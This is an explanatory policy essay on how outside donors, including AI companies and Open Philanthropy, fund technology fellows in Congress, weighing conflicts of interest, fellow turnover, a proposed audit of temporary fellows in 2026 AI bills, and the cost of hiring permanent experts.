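Tim Stretton, who directed POGO's work on congressional oversight, told Bordelon that most people would be concerned if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. Stretton sees a conflict of interest whenever staff help write laws that could benefit the companies paying for them, even indirectly. Sarah Myers West, a former AI adviser at the Federal Trade Commission and then managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, said that technology firms have long used money to tilt policy in their favour.

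The comparison makes the cohort look somewhat worse than it was. The AI companies provided about a third of the money, through a common fund, and AAAS chose the fellows. A closer parallel would be several banks paying a third of the cost of an economics society's fellowship, and one of the fellows joining the Banking Committee. Many people would dislike that too, though probably less.

The companies replied that they took no part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. That doesn't fully answer Stretton, whose objection applies even if AAAS chose the fellows with complete independence. By December 2023 the fellows could read in Politico which companies had helped pay for them, and some might have wanted to work for one of those companies later.

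Mundie also defended the companies' involvement, saying that anyone who wants good policy on a cutting-edge technology should talk to "the people who actually are doing the stuff". That is a good reason for senators to invite engineers to a meeting, as they did at the AI Insight Forums. It is a weaker reason for the engineers' employers to help pay for a senator's staff, because senators rely on their advisers to judge whether the engineers are right. The argument also doesn't fit the cohort very well, since only two of the six fellows had worked for large technology companies.

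The host offices said senators make the decisions. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the banking committee, said Brown would always stand up to industry. An aide to Ron Wyden said the senator "sets the policy direction of his office's tech work". Senators surely do make the big choices, but offices take technical fellows because they can't easily judge technical questions themselves. On the details of a bill, a senator may have little besides the fellow's advice to rely on. Wyden's aide also called congressional offices "woefully underfunded" and said more money for permanent experts would reduce the need for fellowships.

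### Four ways to pay for a fellow

The size of the conflict depends on how a programme raises its money. In 2023 the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a nonprofit linked to the caucus of Black members of Congress, had two technology fellows whose posts carried a company's name. The fellow "presented by" Google worked for Representative Barbara Lee, and the fellow "presented by" Facebook worked for Representative Bennie Thompson. Zach Graves, then executive director of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, told Bordelon that the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said they had no influence over who the fellows were or where they worked.

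TechCongress started with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but Moore said in 2023 that it had since given up such ties and took no corporate money. Horizon's case is less clear-cut. Its main backers have been Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Moskovitz was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he moved that stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit from the stake, but his charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

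| Programme | Main sources of money | Link to AI companies | Who chooses the fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS cohort (2023–24) | Foundations, nonprofits, individuals and five companies | Companies gave about 35 percent | AAAS |
| Horizon | Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropies, and other donors | Main donor had invested in Anthropic | Horizon |
| TechCongress | Philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations, by its 2023 account | No corporate money, by the same account | TechCongress |
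| Caucus Foundation technology fellows (2023) | Google and Facebook as named sponsors | A company's name on each post | The foundation, according to the companies |

TechCongress's model avoids the conflict best, if enough foundations will pay for it. The Caucus Foundation's model has the clearest conflict, but it is also the easiest for outsiders to spot because the sponsor's name is in the title. AAAS's common fund weakened the link between any one company and any one fellow, but it also made the companies harder to identify. The simplest improvement would be for AAAS to publish all its donors and the amounts they gave, which would cost it very little.

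### Can donors change what Congress worries about?

Bordelon had written about Horizon two months before the report on AAAS, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first class of Horizon fellows. By the time of the report, Schumer's three chief partners on AI legislation, Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that build advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

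The critics objected mainly that the funding could skew Congress's priorities. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many in the movement fear that AI could kill everyone. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that focusing on such dangers would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might give AI only one serious look before moving on. If so, time spent on one set of risks would leave less for the other.

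Raji also argued that licensing would help the biggest companies, because few others could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that such rules would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic but not smaller firms, which build less dangerous systems. They could both be right, since a start-up that makes scheduling software would never need a licence, but one that hoped to compete with OpenAI would face a new barrier. OpenAI's chief executive favoured licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". This disagreement makes it hard to believe that Horizon's fellows were simply carrying out the wishes of companies that its main donor had backed.

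Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. But an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it doesn't prove that Horizon turned sceptics away. Even if a programme doesn't screen for beliefs, its fellows can still lean towards the donor's views if people who share the donor's concerns are the most likely to hear of it and apply.

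The charge of skewed attention fits the AAAS cohort poorly. AAAS had sought people from varied fields, including health technology and economics. The fellows' known work was mostly about the present-day harms that Raji wanted Congress to address. Wagstaff worked on teaching consumers about AI, and Booth came away with proposals on lending, discrimination and data protection. Horizon helped fund the cohort, and Heinrich and Rounds had fellows from both programmes, but there is no sign that this pulled the AAAS fellows towards long-term risk. The five companies that also funded the cohort might have preferred less attention to both kinds of harm.

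Events since 2023 have only partly borne out the critics' fear. Congress passed no licensing law and was still debating AI three years later, so it did not use up its one chance on licensing. The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 comes closer to what Raji feared. According to Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, it would require large AI developers to undergo safety audits twice a year and bar states from passing new AI regulations for three years. Much of the action on discrimination, privacy and deepfakes has come through state laws. A critic could see the draft as trading rules on today's harms for rules on the most advanced systems. Shaw doesn't attribute that trade to fellows, though, and describes industry groups lobbying hard to limit state regulation.

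Newer criticism of Horizon, from the right, concerns China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* points to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips, and many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Many people outside effective altruism also want to keep such chips from China, so the fellow's presence is weak evidence of influence. The article also lists nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and mentions fellows who have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic claims.

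The chip dispute also shows that "tech money" is too broad a label. Nvidia, which helped to pay for the AAAS cohort, sells the chips that some Horizon fellows have worked to restrict. In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, began investigating AI fellows in federal agencies. He cited Bordelon's report on Horizon in his letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. In *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, Cruz says that outside-funded staff were helping large companies shape the rules against their competitors. This resembles Raji's worry about licensing, and both think donors are distorting AI policy. But they want to correct it in nearly opposite directions, since Raji thinks AI bias deserves more of Congress's time and Cruz calls "algorithmic discrimination"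 an alarmist phrase.

TechCongress tries to avoid the problem by recruiting people with a general interest in technology policy. Moore told Bordelon that an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was a "red flag". TechCongress has since become a little more specific, and Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* lists energy and climate, government services and scientific research as its current areas of focus. Any programme has to favour some kinds of expertise, so it can't be completely neutral about subjects, but a broad one gives donors less power to set the agenda.

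### Do fellows leave too soon?

In 2023, Kevin Kosar told Bordelon that fellows typically leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up the expertise it needs. This objection would apply even to a fellowship whose funding raised no concerns.

By the end of 2025, 35 of the 130 fellows TechCongress had placed had gone on to full-time jobs on congressional staffs, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers*. That is 27 percent, close to the "just under a third" that Moore gave two years earlier. Kosar is therefore right about most fellows, but too pessimistic in calling it almost impossible for Congress to build expertise this way. Five of the 2025 fellows took staff jobs, and at least two of them now cover AI, one for Senator Cynthia Lummis and the other for the Senate's homeland security committee.

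If two-thirds of all 130 fellows wanted to stay, in line with Moore's estimate, about 87 wanted a job in Congress. Since 35 got one, Congress failed to keep roughly 50 willing technologists over a decade. The estimate is rough because some of them might have turned down the pay. Still, it suggests that much of the turnover comes from Congress's budgets and that ending the fellowships would make the shortage worse.

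Not all the critics want fellows to stay. The Washington Examiner treats permanent job offers to Horizon fellows as a way for Horizon's influence to persist, while Kosar would presumably welcome them. Kosar's position is stronger, because once an office hires a fellow, the public pays the salary and the office can dismiss the person like anyone else on its staff. The former fellow may still hold the views that appealed to the original donor, but other employees may hold those views too.

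### Would Congress be better off without them?

Graves dislikes corporate funding, yet he called programmes like TechCongress and AAAS's a "really valuable kind of stopgap" for committees that have lost their technical staff. He argues that a fellowship does harm if it takes the place of a neutral expert the office would otherwise have hired, but helps if the office would otherwise have nobody and the senator would have to rely on whoever comes to visit.

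The second possibility is much more realistic. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at Graves's foundation, told Transformer in 2026 that congressional staff often come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given them no other direction. Companies are eager to help these staffers. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million.

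Technology companies can also reach ordinary staff directly. Shaw reports that in May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. These aides were on the public payroll, so banning outside-funded fellows would not have affected the trip.

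Moore makes a stronger claim, that technical fellows are "firmer checks on special interests" because they know enough to resist them. This is plausible, since he had to ask a technology company for help himself, and a fellow could have told him which of its answers were facts and which were sales talk. But Moore runs a fellowship, and expertise does not always make people more sceptical of the industry that trained them. A good test would compare how similar offices, with and without technical staff, respond to the same lobbying. The number of fellows who stay in Congress, or of bills their offices introduce, can't settle the question.

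Graves and Hammond have an interest here too. Their foundation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which trains mid-career people already working in Congress or the administration. This avoids some of the problems of lending staff, because the public still pays the participants' salaries and they take what they learn back to their jobs. But outside money still influences who teaches them. The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

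### The proposal to audit fellows

Some senators have proposed checks on outside-funded fellows in the executive branch. In February 2026, Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) with the Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and the Republican Marsha Blackburn. Most of the bill concerns voluntary AI standards and research, but its last section covers "temporary fellows", a term it defines broadly enough to include contractors and consultants who are not federal employees.

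Under the Act, such a fellow and the head of the agency would have to sign a certificate before the fellow did any work for the agency on AI or other emerging technology, promising that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions" (work that only government employees should do). The agency would send a copy to the White House budget office and the leaders of four congressional committees within 30 days. Each year, the agency's inspector general would check how many fellows it had, who paid them, what they did, what legal authority the agency had used to bring them in, and whether everyone had kept to the certificate.

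The bill wouldn't apply to the AAAS cohort, because it takes its definition of "agency" from a law that covers the executive branch and independent regulators but not senators' offices or congressional committees. Senators would be imposing a yearly audit on agencies while leaving their own fellows under the Senate's existing filing rules, which are unevenly enforced. Young's own office hosted a Horizon fellow in 2023.

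Extending the section to Congress would help, but it would need changes. An audit that names whoever pays the fellow could list AAAS and leave out Microsoft. The Senate's own forms have the same gap. Congress could close it by also requiring the names of anyone who gave the fellowship programme more than a certain amount. The certificate would be harder to adapt, because helping to draft laws is a large part of what congressional fellows do.

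Cantwell and Young proposed a rewritten text of an earlier version of the bill for the commerce committee to consider in July 2024. That text, U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), had no such section. The committee approved the bill on 31 July with further amendments, several of them from Cruz, who had opened his investigation of agency fellows that month. He is therefore a likely source of the idea, though Transformer's account of the meeting does not mention fellows among his amendments. The sponsors hoped to attach the 2024 bill to must-pass legislation, but it was left out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

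The 2026 version went to the same committee and is still there, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. But the idea has spread, and a section with the same title appears in Obernolte and Trahan's U.S. House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), and in Blackburn's draft of a broad AI bill in the Senate.

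### Paying for permanent experts

Almost everyone in this debate would prefer Congress to employ its own specialists. Zwetsloot has said he hopes programmes like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary. Kosar told Transformer that he considers privately funded fellowships broadly positive, particularly when they lead skilled people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress relies on the private sector when it "can just hire it itself".

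Congress could rebuild the OTA, as Kosar and Graves proposed in 2018. Graves now thinks an equivalent would cost nearly $100 million a year, about twice the old office's budget in today's money. He also thinks it would need a different design, because committees have less power than they did in the 1990s. A new OTA would give every member a source of technical advice that no company had paid for but, like the old one, it would not put specialists in senators' offices.

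To pay for AI staff itself, Congress would have to give offices and committees more money. Six specialists on AAAS's usual stipend would cost little more than half a million dollars a year before benefits and overheads, which Congress could easily afford. Recruiting would be harder, because AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress can't match. Britain has dealt with a similar problem by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. But the first AAAS cohort had far more applicants than places, so some specialists will accept a modest salary to work in Congress, at least for a year.

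Kosar has also suggested expanding the Government Accountability Office's technology team and creating a congressional office that specialises in how to design regulations. He points out that Congress can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes and that they account for a tiny share of federal spending. But voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few members are willing to ask for more.
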